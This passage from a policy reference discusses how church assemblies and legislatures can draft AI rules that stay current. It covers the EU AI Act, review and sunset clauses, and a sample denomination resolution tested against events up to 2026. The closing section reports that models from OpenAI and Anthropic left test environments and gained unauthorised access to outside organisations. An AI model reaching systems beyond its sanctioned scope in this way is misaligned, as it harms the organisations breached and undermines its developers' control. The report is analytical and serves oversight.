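| December 2023 | Parliament and the Council reach a deal | A separate chapter with two levels of duty |
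| August 2025 | The new chapter starts to apply | Makers of general-purpose models have duties of their own |

Under the new chapter, every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The old categories remain for finished products. The new rules apply to a general-purpose model wherever it is used, and an office that uses one to rank applicants must follow separate rules for that use.

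France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 that the Act should regulate applications of AI "and not the technology as such", and some industry groups said much the same. They had a point, since the chapter singles out one kind of technology and so departs from technology neutrality. But in this case the detailed, technology-specific addition kept the law relevant, because consistent neutrality would have left the makers of the most widely used AI systems with hardly any duties.

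Schrepel concludes that the repair worked only because legislators had not yet adopted the Act when ChatGPT appeared. If they had adopted it before November 2022, its structure would have been fixed before these models mattered commercially. The dates support this. The Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law, and the new chapter began to apply 12 months later. At that pace, if the Act had already been in force and the Commission had proposed a separate law the day after ChatGPT's release, the new duties would have begun to apply around February 2027, a year and a half later than they did.

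Schrepel may exaggerate the delay. In 2026 the EU amended the adopted Act in less than eight months, although those amendments mainly moved deadlines and added a ban. Replacing the principle that organizes the whole law is a larger job. But Schrepel's point is correct for an institution that meets every three years. A church that adopted the same scheme in the summer of 2022 would have had no regular chance to rebuild it until 2025.

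Schrepel's account makes the failure look more sudden than it was. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, which could write, translate and answer questions, since June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal. The Slovenian text shows that officials had noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT, even if their first answer was to leave such systems out. Anyone could have found the flaw without predicting the future, by asking whether any product already on sale had no particular purpose.

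Defossez and Napier think the repair hasn't gone far enough, because the remaining categories still depend on a system's purpose when someone deploys it and so can't catch one that drifts from low risk to high risk in use. The Act partly addresses this by making a business take over the maker's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. That covers a manager who decides to use a writing assistant for hiring, but not a change that nobody decides on, as when a parish puts a chatbot on its website to give out service times and lonely parishioners begin confiding in it. The worry is plausible, but no one can measure it yet. Defossez and Napier base it on the text of the law, not on cases, and there can't be many cases before the duties for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027.

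The next category to fail may be the one that separates research from products. Defossez and Napier point out that the Act excludes AI systems that companies develop solely for scientific research. Lawyers are arguing over the 2026 hacking incidents because of a similar gap in the definition of a general-purpose model. Both gaps rest on the assumption that AI can't do much harm before someone sells it.

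### Details that still work

The White House report also described a rule that had just taken effect, requiring small commercial drones to weigh less than 55 pounds, stay at or below 400 feet, fly only in daylight, remain within sight of a licensed operator and keep away from people on the ground. In 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration allowed flights at night and some flights over people, and in 2025 it proposed rules for flying drones beyond the operator's sight. The 55-pound and 400-foot limits still apply to ordinary flights under the rule.

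The numerical limits on drone weight and altitude outlasted the restrictions that sound more general. The limits reflect the danger to other people, because a heavy drone does more damage when it falls and most aircraft with pilots on board stay above 500 feet. The other restrictions partly reflected what operators and their equipment could manage safely in 2016, and that improved. A specific number can therefore last a long time if it measures the harm. A compute threshold goes out of date quickly because it measures an input instead.

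The AI Act's bans also apply to what AI is used for, whatever the technology. Since February 2025 no one in the EU may use AI to score people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or to read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can break the second rule with a camera and a 2015 program or with a 2026 chatbot. Even the high-risk list works when it describes uses. "Sorting job applications" was on it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the same wording covers using ChatGPT for that task. The list failed only when legislators expected it to classify every existing system.

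Defossez and Napier argue that the bans contain dangerous loopholes. The safety exception is an obvious candidate, since a haulage company could present a camera that watches drivers' faces as a check for tiredness. Lists of bans also have gaps, such as the one on non-consensual sexual images that legislators filled in July 2026. But a gap is much easier to fix than a false assumption, because legislators can add a ban without rewriting the others.

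If a church committee sorts software into office, teaching and pastoral tools, with progressively stricter rules, the same chatbot will belong in all three groups. The committee could instead require anyone who uses software to answer a person in distress to make sure a member of the pastoral staff reads the exchange that day. It would then no longer need to decide what kind of tool the chatbot is.

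### Which method would have caught the failures

None of the four drafting methods would have dealt with every failure. The table gives a judgement for each case, and some cells are guesses.

| What failed | General wording | Standing body | Scheduled review | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that general AI was decades away | Yes, by leaving it out | Yes, with regular updates | Too slow | Yes, had anything followed from it |
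| "Human-defined objectives" | Yes, "objectives" is enough | Yes | Yes, as the delay did little harm | No, there is nothing to count |
| Robots must have a body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| Sorting AI by intended purpose | No | Only with power over the whole scheme | Too slow | Possibly |

General wording does well on the first three and fails on the fourth, because "intended purpose" was itself general wording.

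A standing body would have struggled with the fourth case for a different reason. The Commission's power to add uses to the high-risk list doesn't let it add a chapter to the law. If legislators had passed the 2021 draft unchanged, the Commission could have added individual uses of ChatGPT to the list in 2023, but the model's makers would still have had almost no duties. In December 2022, the Council proposed letting the Commission work out how the existing duties should apply to general-purpose systems. That might have been quicker than writing a new chapter, but it would have applied rules written for single-purpose products to models with no specific purpose. An institution that trusts its board could give it a narrower emergency power to adopt a temporary rule, lasting until the next meeting, for cases that fit no category.

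Whether a scheduled review catches a major change depends on luck. AI100 returns to the same standing questions every five years, which works well for comparing periods. The second panel's report, AI100 (2021), came out in September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT, and the third came out almost four years after ChatGPT. By then the panel had given up on keeping pace. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, its members wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it". The EU's timetable would have done no better. If the 2021 draft AI Act had become law unchanged in the middle of 2022, the first full review would have been due in 2027. The yearly reviews would have covered only the list of high-risk uses, so they would have missed a fault in the idea behind the list.

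The 2016 officials came closest to a working trigger. They asked researchers which milestones might show that general AI was approaching, and got three sorts of answer. The first was success at broad, loosely structured tasks, such as a robot doing all the routine housecleaning. The second was a single method that could do what had previously needed several. The third was solving specific problems such as transfer learning, where a system uses what it learned in one task to pick up another, so that a program trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. Large language models had reached the second and third milestones by about 2023, but nobody has built the housecleaning robot.

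The officials also recommended that a subcommittee watch for such milestones, report on them to senior leaders and update the list. But they didn't say what should happen when a milestone was reached, so no finding would trigger a review of their conclusion that superintelligence should hardly affect policy. One more sentence could have required the government to reconsider that conclusion within 90 days of the first milestone.

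A trigger for a category is harder to write because the drafters don't know which product will make the category fail. But they can count the cases that don't fit. Suppose a denomination's head office answers 200 questions a year about its AI rules and files each one under a category in the text. In an ordinary year, perhaps four questions fit no category or fit two that give conflicting answers. If the number jumps to 40, something has changed, even if nobody at head office knows what. A rule that sends the categories back to the board once one question in ten doesn't fit would have taken effect within months of ChatGPT's release, and the drafters could have written it without knowing anything about AI.

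## Whether delegated powers, reviews and expiry dates are used

Any clause that leaves work for later depends on someone doing that work. For example, counting the questions that fit no category helps only if the board that receives the count then meets and changes something. Supporters of delegated powers, reviews and expiry dates generally assume that institutions will do what their own texts require, while critics expect late reports and routine renewals. Both can cite examples, so it is more useful to ask how often each happens. The longest records come from institutions that were reviewing laws and agencies decades before ChatGPT.

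### Eight EU laws on paper

Schrepel, who doubts that anyone can write lasting rules for AI, has checked how far EU laws provide for their own revision. The study came out in 2026, after a short version in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*. Schrepel assessed eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria. Three concern data, such as whether officials must monitor the law's effects, three concern what prompts a revision, four concern how officials can change the text, and four concern who takes part.

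| Feature | How many of the eight laws have it |
|---|---|
| Scheduled reviews, usually every three to five years | Nearly all |
| A duty to collect data on the law's effects | About three-quarters |
| Indicators for judging when to revise | Two, the Chips Act and the AI Act |
| Monitoring in real time | One, the Digital Services Act |
| Anyone besides the Commission able to start a revision | None |

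The last row has little to do with these eight laws in particular, because the EU treaties give the Commission almost sole power to propose legislation of any kind. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal but can't write one themselves.

The two laws with indicators don't tie them to any action. The Chips Act, on semiconductors, requires officials to report figures such as the number of organisations taking part and the venture capital that small firms raise, but no one has to reopen the law because of them. Under the AI Act, new technology and new risks are grounds for revision, but the Commission decides whether to propose a revision. The other six laws rely on phrases such as "where appropriate".

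A study of legal texts can't show whether anyone follows them. The Commission could be two years late with every review a high-scoring law requires, and legislators could amend a low-scoring law within months. Some of the eight laws can't be checked yet. The first review of the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, is due in 2030. The scores also depend on one person's reading. Schrepel writes that the Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list but can't remove them. Article 7 allows removal under two conditions, which a second scorer would probably have noticed.

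### How often EU reviews arrive on time

The best figures on practice come from the European Court of Auditors' 2018 *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, which examined 133 reviews from four Commission departments, covering 2013 to 2016. Of the 85 checked for punctuality, 69 were late. The average delay was just over a year, and for full evaluations it was more than 16 months. The Commission rarely explained the delays to Parliament and the Council. Some delays arose because national governments had applied the laws late or been slow to send data.

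The critics are therefore right that reviews were late, but 79 of the 88 finished reviews set out clear conclusions or next steps. Getting legislators to respond to them was harder. The auditors searched agendas and minutes for reactions to 77 reports and found that Parliament had taken up 17 within six months and the Council 27. Members may have used others later, when a related bill came up, but the Commission did not have their reactions while it was planning its next steps.

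One review from that period found a serious problem that the Commission then overlooked. In November 2013, in a review of the rules for approving new vehicles, the Commission acknowledged that the official test might not represent real driving and that cars could be emitting more than the legal limits. Two months later it published an assessment of new vehicle emissions rules that took no account of this finding. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had cheated on the tests. This was worse than anything in the review, but if the Commission had followed up its own finding, it would have been measuring emissions on the road sooner.

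Legislators have kept adding review clauses. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke (2024) counted them for the European Parliament's research service in *Review clauses in EU legislation adopted during the second half*. Of 240 laws adopted under the ordinary procedure between January 2022 and September 2024, 178 had one, a record share of about 75%. The count doesn't cover how many of these reviews the Commission went on to deliver.

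Two other figures are relevant to anyone writing about AI in a hurry. Of 37 emergency measures that legislators passed quickly during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, 28 had no review clause, although hasty laws are the most likely to need one. Of the 150 laws that called for a full review, 40 set the first for within two years. The Commission recommends waiting three or four years, because officials need that long to collect evidence. A review held too early may find nothing to report and still count as done.

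Delay does much more harm in a slow-cycle institution than in the EU. Parliament will still be sitting if a Commission report comes a year late, but a church report that comes a month after a triennial convention has to wait almost three years for a vote. If a church's reviewers ran late by the 16 months that the auditors found, their report would have to be due about a year and a half before the convention to be sure of arriving in time. If they then finished on time, their evidence would be a year and a half old at the vote, which for an AI text is long enough to justify a short update just before the meeting.

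### Texas and the agencies that close by default

The Texas legislature meets in regular session only every two years. Under a 1977 law, most state agencies close on a set date unless legislators pass a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes how the commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, prepares for that vote. Its staff began evaluating agencies for the 2027 session in September 2025 and will finish by January 2027. The commission holds a public hearing on each agency, votes on recommendations and reports to the legislature in February. Legislators then have until June to act on a bill for each agency.

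Since 1977 the commission has reviewed 603 agencies and programmes. The state abolished 42 of them and consolidated 54, so about five in six carried on as separate bodies. Two older reports show the same pattern over single sessions:

| Outcome | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued | 21 | 14 |
| Abolished | 2 | 1 |
| Abolished, with functions transferred | 4 | 1 |
| Sunset date extended by two years | 2 | 1 |

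These counts come from the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 79th Legislature* (2005) and its *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007).

The low closure rate doesn't show that renewal is routine, because a state always needs someone to license doctors and even a careful review would be expected to close few agencies. It is more informative that since 2001 legislators have passed 80% of the changes in law that the commission recommended. That figure is the commission's own, and it counts a new reporting duty the same as a merger. Still, most bills filed in Texas fail, so the expiry date seems to help pass proposals that would otherwise have failed.

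Reviews of alcohol regulation in Texas have had mixed results. When staff reviewed the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission in 2018 and 2019, they found that it still enforced laws largely unchanged since 1935, just after Prohibition. Legislators then cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. But earlier reviews of the agency, in 2005 and 2007, had left the 1935 framework in place.

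In 2025 the Texas Lottery Commission became one of the few agencies to close. Reviewers had found it passive and without a clear vision for its future. Neither bill to continue it passed, so it ceased to exist on September 1, and legislators gave the lottery to the state's licensing department with a new end date of September 2029. A scandal also contributed to the closure. In 2023 a group had won a $95 million jackpot by buying almost every combination of numbers, and many legislators were furious.

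Expiry dates have also given politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without passing a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board and four smaller licensing boards. Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, had used that bill as leverage for unrelated measures on property tax and which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called a special session, and legislators kept the boards. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, objects to such "must pass" bills because it believes interest groups use them to make government bigger. It wants the legislature to repeal the provisions that create them.

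The most useful feature of the Texas system for AI may be that its reviews already happen on a schedule. The standard questions for every agency now include whether it uses AI, who oversees the systems and how they affect its work. Adding these questions to existing reviews meant that Texas did not have to set up separate AI reviews for agencies such as the prison service and the board of nursing.

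### Standards that nobody has to defend

ISO's committees also review on a schedule, but a standard stays in force if they do nothing. However, under ISO's rules, a committee should confirm a standard only if at least five countries use it, and should otherwise withdraw it. A church could copy this by asking how many congregations have consulted a section of its AI policy since the last meeting.

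Scheduled reviews don't always catch outdated standards. In 1995 ISO and the IEC published a vocabulary of AI centred on expert systems, programs that follow rules drawn from human specialists. It stayed in place until a merged computing vocabulary replaced it in 2015. By then it should have come up for review about three times, while machine learning was becoming the dominant approach in the field.

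Anyone could compile figures for all standards from ISO's online catalogue, which gives each one a status code, such as 90.93 for confirmed, 90.92 for needing revision and 95.99 for withdrawn. A high share of confirmations would prove little by itself, because a committee that confirms a standard for screw threads every five years may be right every time.

### The AI Act's first two years

The first wide-ranging reviews of the AI Act aren't due until 2028 and 2029. The record up to December 2026 consists mainly of documents that companies needed before their duties began:

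| Document | Deadline | Published | Start of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on banned practices | None in the Act | February 4, 2025 | February 2, 2025 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | July 10, 2025 | August 2, 2025 |
| Guidelines on transparency | None in the Act | July 20, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |
| Guidelines on what counts as high-risk | February 2, 2026 | Draft on May 19, 2026 | August 2, 2026, later moved to December 2, 2027 |
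| Technical standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | First one in October 2026 | The same |

Officials seem to have worked more towards the date the duties began than towards their own deadlines. The code of practice came ten weeks late but three weeks before companies had to comply. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported the transparency guidelines 13 days before the duties they explain began. The high-risk documents were delayed longest, and the Commission had already proposed postponing the duties by the time the guidelines fell due. Five documents are too few to prove a pattern, but one would be plausible, because people who must comply complain most as a start date approaches.

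The Commission also gave little warning that its guidelines on high-risk systems would be late. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's summary, *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the senior Commission official Renate Nikolay signalled a possible delay on January 26, 2026, a week before the deadline. The Commission then released a draft for public consultation, so companies had to wait longer for a final text (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

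The late harmonised standards did the most damage. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements, so it doesn't have to prove compliance another way. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed both deadlines. The first standard to appear covers how AI companies manage quality, and the rest are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

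Delegated powers have produced even less. One lets the Commission change the compute threshold for general-purpose models. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of that threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk. The Commission appears not to have adopted any delegated act under the AI Act yet, and the threshold is still 10^25. Schrepel complained in The Regulatory Review that such acts are slow and often politicised. Officials may simply have put optional work behind work with a deadline.

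One review clause started years before the power it was meant to inform. Under Springlex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, the first two of the Commission's yearly assessments of the high-risk list and the bans were due by August 2025 and August 2026. But the Commission's power to add high-risk uses starts only in December 2027, so the early assessments could at most have led to a proposal for a new law. The bans that legislators added in July 2026 had a more obvious cause, which was that some months earlier people had used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce large numbers of sexual images of real women without their consent.

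### Six days before the deadline

Legislators made the only substantial changes to the AI Act through an ordinary law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on May 7, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament voted for it on June 16 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect on July 27 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

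The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, but legislators delayed them by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the missing standards were one of the stated reasons.

The legislators acted because companies would soon have had to meet duties that nobody had finished explaining, though no review clause required them to act. A fixed start date works much like a sunset clause in that respect, since doing nothing has consequences that someone will complain about.

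Defenders of such clauses can accurately say that the EU noticed a real problem and fixed it in time, but critics can also accurately say that legislators postponed everyone else's deadlines because the standards bodies had missed two of their own. The autumn of 2027 will provide better evidence, because if the standards are still unfinished then, companies will have good reason to expect another postponement.

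### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law in May 2024 despite public misgivings, and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. The law required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, did not discriminate. A state task force then looked for changes that industry and consumer groups could both accept, and reported in February 2025.

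A bill to amend the law failed that May. Legislators returned in August 2025 for a special session, which Polis had called mainly to address a budget shortfall. They again couldn't agree on amendments, so they delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026. In spring 2026, weeks before that date, they replaced the law with a narrower one due to start in January 2027, so the 2024 duty of care never took effect. The new law is mostly about telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision and explaining the result.

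Polis had given legislators more than 20 months to improve the law, and they had a task force to advise them, yet both times they reached a decision only as the start date approached. The politics of a start date also favour delay. The companies that would bear the new duties are organised and know what compliance will cost. The people the duties would protect have never had the protection, so few of them notice when it does not arrive. They would be more likely to notice if a protection they were used to having expired.

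Colorado's legislature meets every year, and the governor could call it into special session in August. A church that meets every three years would have had only one chance to amend the law before it took effect.

### What the working clauses had in common

Some of these clauses led to substantive decisions, and others led to delay or nothing. Four features might explain the difference: a named owner, paid staff, a consequence for inaction, and a fixed place on the deciding body's agenda. The table also includes the Methodist resolutions, which expire after eight years.

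| Clause | Named owner | Paid staff | Cost of doing nothing | Fixed place on the agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas agency expiry dates | Yes | Yes | The agency closes | Yes | Most agencies kept, many changed |
| Methodist resolutions | Yes | Yes | The resolution lapses | Yes | Agency rescued 36 from a postponed meeting |
| EU review clauses | Yes | Yes | None | No | 69 of 85 late, few discussed promptly |
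| AI Act compute threshold | Yes | Yes | None | No | Unchanged |
| AI Act start date for high-risk duties | Yes | Yes | Duties begin without standards | No | Postponed with six days to spare |
| Colorado start date | A temporary task force | Some | Disputed duties begin | No | Postponed, then replaced |

Four in five of the EU's reviews came late, even though they had a named owner, a large staff and a legal deadline. A named owner and a budget are evidently not enough to get a review done on time. They may still be necessary, since neither of the clauses that worked relied on volunteers alone. But a church that gives its AI committee $50,000 and no incentive to meet its deadline will probably get a late report.

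Whether a clause is used seems to depend most on whether inaction has consequences. Every clause in the table that attached consequences to inaction led to a decision of some kind. But for the two start dates, legislators mainly set new dates, because by the time they paid attention they had no time for anything else. In Texas, staff start work 16 months before the session opens, so legislators who must act have something better to vote for than an extension. Even so, three of the 46 agencies in the table for 2005 and 2007 got two-year extensions.

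The effect of an expiry date also depends on whom the lapse would affect. Closing the Texas Medical Board would have hurt every patient and doctor in the state, so the governor called legislators back. If a paragraph on chatbots lapsed from a church's AI policy, hardly anyone at the convention might notice. An expiry date is a safe way to remove such a paragraph when it is old, but it won't make delegates think about it. They will do that only if the lapse would remove something people use, such as a permission that several hundred parishes depend on.

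A fixed place on the agenda is the cheapest of the four features. In Texas, each agency that faces closure has its own bill, so legislators have to consider it or knowingly let it fail. In Brussels, nobody had to put the Commission's reports on any agenda, and most went undiscussed for at least six months. A church can avoid this at no cost by requiring the assembly to vote on the reviewers' recommendation, even when they recommend no change.

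Six clauses are a small sample, and the table includes only clauses that someone kept records of. Texas and the Methodists both have all four features, so their success can't show which feature matters. The ranking rests mostly on the three EU cases, where the same institutions were in charge but only one case had a consequence.

### Data that would settle the argument

The European Parliament already has most of the data for a better test. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke listed 178 laws with review clauses and recorded what each clause requires. Someone could add the date each report arrived, whether a committee discussed it, and whether legislators changed the law afterwards. Some of the reports with two-year deadlines are already due.

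The larger list would also help test whether Schrepel's criteria predict a law's record. The correlation between a law's score and its record would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with eight laws, but only about 0.16 with the 150 laws that require a full review.

However, legislators don't add review clauses at random. They may add them to laws they expect to cause trouble, which would probably change more often anyway. An institution could avoid this problem by choosing at random which of its resolutions expire. The Methodists, who have about 175 resolutions up for renewal at each conference, could let half expire unless delegates renewed them and keep the other half in force unless delegates repealed them, though they would have to amend their church law first. A smaller body would need to pool its results with those of others, because if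 it had 20 resolutions and changed six in one group of ten and three in the other, the difference could easily be luck.

Counting changes still wouldn't show whether reviewers were right to leave the other texts alone. Independent readers would have to check the facts, categories and requests in the texts an assembly renewed unchanged, and the results those texts give in current cases, without knowing which default applied. The share they found out of date would measure routine renewal directly. In Texas, where five in six agencies survive review, no one has published the equivalent figure, so neither side can say how many should have survived.

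## A sample position for a three-year cycle, tested against events since 2024

The EU's AI Act combines all four drafting methods in some form, but it is 144 pages long. A church assembly needs a text that delegates can read and debate in an afternoon. The resolution below is this reference's own example for an imagined denomination, and no church has adopted it. The denomination's Assembly met in June 2024 and meets again in June 2027. In between, a Church Council meets twice a year and a General Secretary runs the head office.

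### The stronger text

> **Resolution on artificial intelligence, June 30, 2024**
>
> **1. Principles**
>
> (a) The pastor and church council answer for everything their congregation publishes, sends or does, whatever tools it uses.
>
> (b) A member of the pastoral staff must read every request for pastoral care by the end of the next day, whoever or whatever sends the first reply.
>
> (c) No congregation may let people believe they are talking with a person when they are talking with a machine.
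>
> (d) The church asks everyone who develops or uses AI to prevent it from seriously harming others, and to make any such harm public.
>
> **2. AI Committee**
>
> The Church Council appoints seven people, none of whom may work for a company that sells AI. Until the next regular Assembly closes, the Committee:
>
> (a) must issue a new edition of the annex every January and July;
>
> (b) may decide what section 1 requires in a new case, and may add duties that protect people, but may not relax any duty;
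>
> (c) may speak for the church on 1(d) if the Council agrees;
>
> (d) must report to the Assembly, which must vote on its recommendations.
>
> The Council may cancel any decision of the Committee. If the Committee stops meeting, the General Secretary takes over its duties.
>
> **3. Expiry**
>
> Each edition of the annex expires one year after its date. Section 1 stays in force until an Assembly changes it.
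>
> **4. Triggers**
>
> (a) If a developer or a public authority confirms that an AI system has caused serious harm that nobody intended, the Committee must tell the Council within 60 days whether the church should change its rules. One report may cover several events.
>
> (b) If this text leaves unanswered more than one in ten of the AI questions that congregations send to head office in any half-year, the Committee must propose answers within 90 days.
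>
> (c) In case of doubt, the Committee must treat a condition as met.
>
> **Annex: AI as of June 1, 2024**
>
> Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write a letter or sermon that many readers would take for a person's work. They sometimes invent facts and sources. They often fail at problems that need many steps of reasoning. They usually answer one request at a time, and a person decides what to do with the answer. These facts illustrate the principles and do not limit them.

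### Reasons for the wording

Section 1 gives congregations duties and no permissions, because a neutrally worded permission allows more as tools get stronger. The duty to read each request by the next day replaces the softer duty to "consider" it in the earlier pastoral-care example, because a parish can check whether someone read a message more easily than whether a pastor considered it. Although the deadline is a number, it should last, because it limits how long a person in trouble has to wait.

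The rule against machines posing as people covers only conversations. Delegates would probably have split over whether a pastor may sign a condolence letter that software wrote, so the text leaves that to the Committee. The request to outsiders covers everyone who "develops or uses" AI, a wider group than those who sell it. A company that hid a serious harm would plainly go against it.

The sample position does not define AI. The three rules for congregations work without a definition, and the Committee can settle doubtful cases under the rest. A church can leave the term undefined because nobody pays a fine if the Committee gets it wrong.

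Product names appear only in the annex. It is dated four weeks before the vote, so staff had to update its facts even though the drafters had finished the rest nine months earlier. Haynie Ware took a similar precaution in the note to the 2025 Canadian motion, listing things that might change within three years, such as AI's environmental impact and the copyright rules for training data.

The Committee can tighten the rules alone because tightening them by mistake would mostly just inconvenience congregations, and the Council can cancel the change within about six months. The annex expires after a year so that, if the volunteers stop updating it, congregations have no official description of AI instead of a false one. The expiry date probably won't make anyone write a new edition, since hardly anyone loses anything when a description lapses, so the General Secretary has to step in. Both triggers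 lead only to reports and proposals, so a false alarm wastes a meeting at worst.

### The weaker text

> **Resolution on chatbots, June 30, 2024**
>
> 1. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot predict the next word in a text. They cannot reason, and experts do not expect them to match trained professionals before 2030.
>
> 2. For that reason, no congregation may use a chatbot to answer a request for pastoral care.
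>
> 3. Congregations may use chatbots to draft letters and sermons if a person approves each draft.
>
> 4. The church asks Congress to make companies test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations before releasing it.
>
> 5. A task force on generative AI will report to the 2027 Assembly.

A sensible committee could have written the weaker text. President Biden's executive order, then in force, used the 10^26 threshold. The explanation attached to The Episcopal Church's *Support Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a resolution Laura Curlin proposed to that year's convention, names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and two image generators. The weaker text is also easier to use, because a parish secretary can see at once that chatbots may draft letters but may not answer people in distress.

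### The first reasoning models

On September 12, 2024, 74 days after the imagined vote, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to work through problems at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 reached the 89th percentile in competitive programming and scored above PhD level on a set of science questions.

The weaker text was immediately open to challenge. It bans chatbots in pastoral care on the grounds that they cannot reason, so a pastor who wanted to use o1 could argue that the ban no longer had a basis. No one in the church could settle the argument before June 2027. Supporters of the forecast could still reply that an exam is not a job, but that reply became harder to defend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and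 attributed the change to reasoning models.

In the stronger text, the annex sentence about problems with many steps also went out of date that day. The Committee had to replace it in January 2025, so the church's official description of AI was wrong for about four months. No congregation's duties changed, because none depended on how well a chatbot reasons.

### Agents that work for hours

By 2026, AI agents could do tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure with its existing tasks.

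Suppose a parish gives such an agent its email account and a list of members to contact. If an agent counts as a chatbot under the weaker text, the parish has broken the rules because nobody approved each draft. Otherwise, the parish has no rules to follow. The stronger text makes the pastor and church council answerable either way, and still requires someone on the pastoral staff to read each request for care by the next day.

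But answerability comes after the fact. If the agent wrote to 500 members overnight with the wrong date for a funeral, the council would have to apologise, but nothing in section 1 would have required anyone to check the message first. The Committee could add such a duty if it foresaw the need.

The next-day rule could also become unworkable for a small parish. A website agent that talks with anyone at any hour might raise a parish's requests for care from five a day to 100. At three minutes each, reading them would take a member of staff five hours a day. A small parish would have to break the rule or close the service, and because the Committee may not relax any duty, the rule would stay in force until the 2027 Assembly. It would have been better to let the Committee relax a rule for one year with the Council's consent.

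We can't know whether the trigger on unanswered questions would have worked, because the church is imaginary and receives no questions. A trigger based on how long a task an agent can complete would have been worse, however. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute explains that capping the computing budget in a test cuts off the longest tasks first and so understates what a model can do. In one simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded until the testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens. A church that relied on a test with a smaller budget would have concluded that no model could carry out the attack.

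### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo's encyclical, which the Vatican released on May 25, 2026, is a different kind of test because it changed what other Christians were teaching about AI, not what AI could do. Neither text would have required the church to respond. Under the weaker text, the task force could have discussed the encyclical in its 2027 report. Under the stronger text, the Committee could have used it to interpret the principles but could not have changed them.

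The stronger text covers little compared with the encyclical. Leo signed the encyclical on the anniversary of a letter about wages and working conditions, while the sample contains nothing about jobs. Curlin had proposed that the church support retraining for workers harmed by generative AI. The sample lasted partly because it takes a position on so few subjects. If the 2024 delegates read the encyclical and wished they had defended workers, their text would be incomplete but not false.

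Leo also combined principles with a standing body. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026), the day after signing he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it. A pope can enlarge such a commission's powers at any time, whereas the imagined Assembly had to get the Committee's powers right in one vote.

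### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 past test runs.

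The weaker text fails here because it would have Congress require companies to test models before release, and the harm happened during such testing. OpenAI's unreleased model was a research prototype that it never meant to sell, and Anthropic had no plans for a general release of one of its three models. Curlin's proposal has a similar gap because it would have companies put safety measures "in their products".

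The stronger text's request applied because it covers everyone who develops AI. OpenAI's disclosure would also have met the trigger on unintended harm, making the Committee's report due by September 19. The Committee might have concluded that no congregation needed to change anything, but it could have asked the Council's permission to press for stricter testing rules. The church would have had a considered view within two months instead of eleven.

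The wording of that trigger matters. A drafter in 2024 might have written "if an AI system escapes human control", and the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) suggests that this condition was met. Anthropic denies that Claude tried to escape. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left it connected, so the models mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. With the 2024 wording, a committee could have spent its 60 days debating what counts as an escape.

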